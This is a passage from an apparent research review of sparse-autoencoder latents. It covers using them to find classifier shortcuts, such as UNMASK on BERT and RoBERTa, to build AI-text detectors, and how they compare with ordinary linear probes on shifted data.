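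A classifier may ignore such a pattern, so the next steps test whether the classifier relies on it. First, UNMASK examines texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label usually associated with it. A classifier that relies on the pattern will still often predict the usual label. For patterns that pass this test, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and a second model checks the result. If the probability of the usual label falls significantly, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

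UNMASK's rewriting preserves the meaning, and so the correct label, which makes a changed prediction evidence of a shortcut. Cheng and Li's score lacks this safeguard. When a prediction changes, Top-K selection is also more likely to keep the component, whereas UNMASK marks the pattern as a shortcut to suppress.

UNMASK confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs. The same correlation in the data can therefore affect one model and not another. Retraining the last layer on groups defined by the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on overlapping words. On CivilComments, this matched the 70.1 per cent worst-group accuracy of retraining with hand-labelled groups.

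Better group balance could explain much of this gain, and filtering out the unconfirmed pattern made no clear difference on CivilComments. The causal check was more informative for sentiment classification, where it found no patterns that the classifier used, and retraining with the unused patterns did not help.

### A detector that generalised better

The strongest result for SAE latents on unfamiliar text comes from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* by Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026). They trained ℓ1-penalised logistic regression classifiers on SAE latents from Gemma-2-2B to distinguish human-written from AI-written text. Some versions used only latents whose written descriptions accurately predicted when the latents were active. The table gives AUC in per cent.

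| Classifier | Familiar text | New set 1 | New set 2 | New set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned model | 99.5 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 91.7 |
| Latents of the original model | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Same, well-described latents only | 95.2 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 93.0 |

The latents of the original model beat the fine-tuned detector on all three new sets, by 8.6 points on the second. But the latents of the *fine-tuned* model did slightly worse than the detector. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from leaving the language model unchanged. Fine-tuning probably fitted the model too closely to the training texts.

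Explicit selection did not produce the gain either. Keeping only the well-described latents lowered AUC on every set. After Dugan and colleagues adapted the SAE to texts from the detection task, the same filter changed AUC on the new sets by less than a point. The filter selects latents that people can understand, not latents with a large causal effect. The ℓ1 penalty may still have helped by dropping unhelpful latents, but the comparison does not include an ordinary linear probe on the original model's activations, so it is unclear whether the latents were needed.

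### Why the results conflict

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones in an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues. That study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a method that learns which tokens to weight most. Dugan and colleagues also use each latent's highest activation, so their comparison needs an ordinary probe with the same access to the text.

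Whether selection helps also depends on the type of shift. CivilComments, MultiNLI and the beer reviews contain known shortcuts, and a method that reduces reliance on them can improve worst-group accuracy, which measures the harm they cause. When "living room" is translated into French, however, the relevant latent stops activating, and removing other latents cannot reactivate it.

How much the ranking matters is less clear. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shortlists latents by class means and then tests them by intervention, but it measures how well each latent steers generated text, not how well it supports a classifier. Guo and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues compare the two types of ranking directly, but they also measure effects on a language model's output.

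No one seems to have run the comparison described earlier, of causal, correlational, random and complete sets of components, on latents and tested the resulting probes on shifted text. Doing so would show whether selection makes the probes more robust. The test should include both a known shortcut and a change of language, because a causal ranking might help with the first but is unlikely to help with the second.
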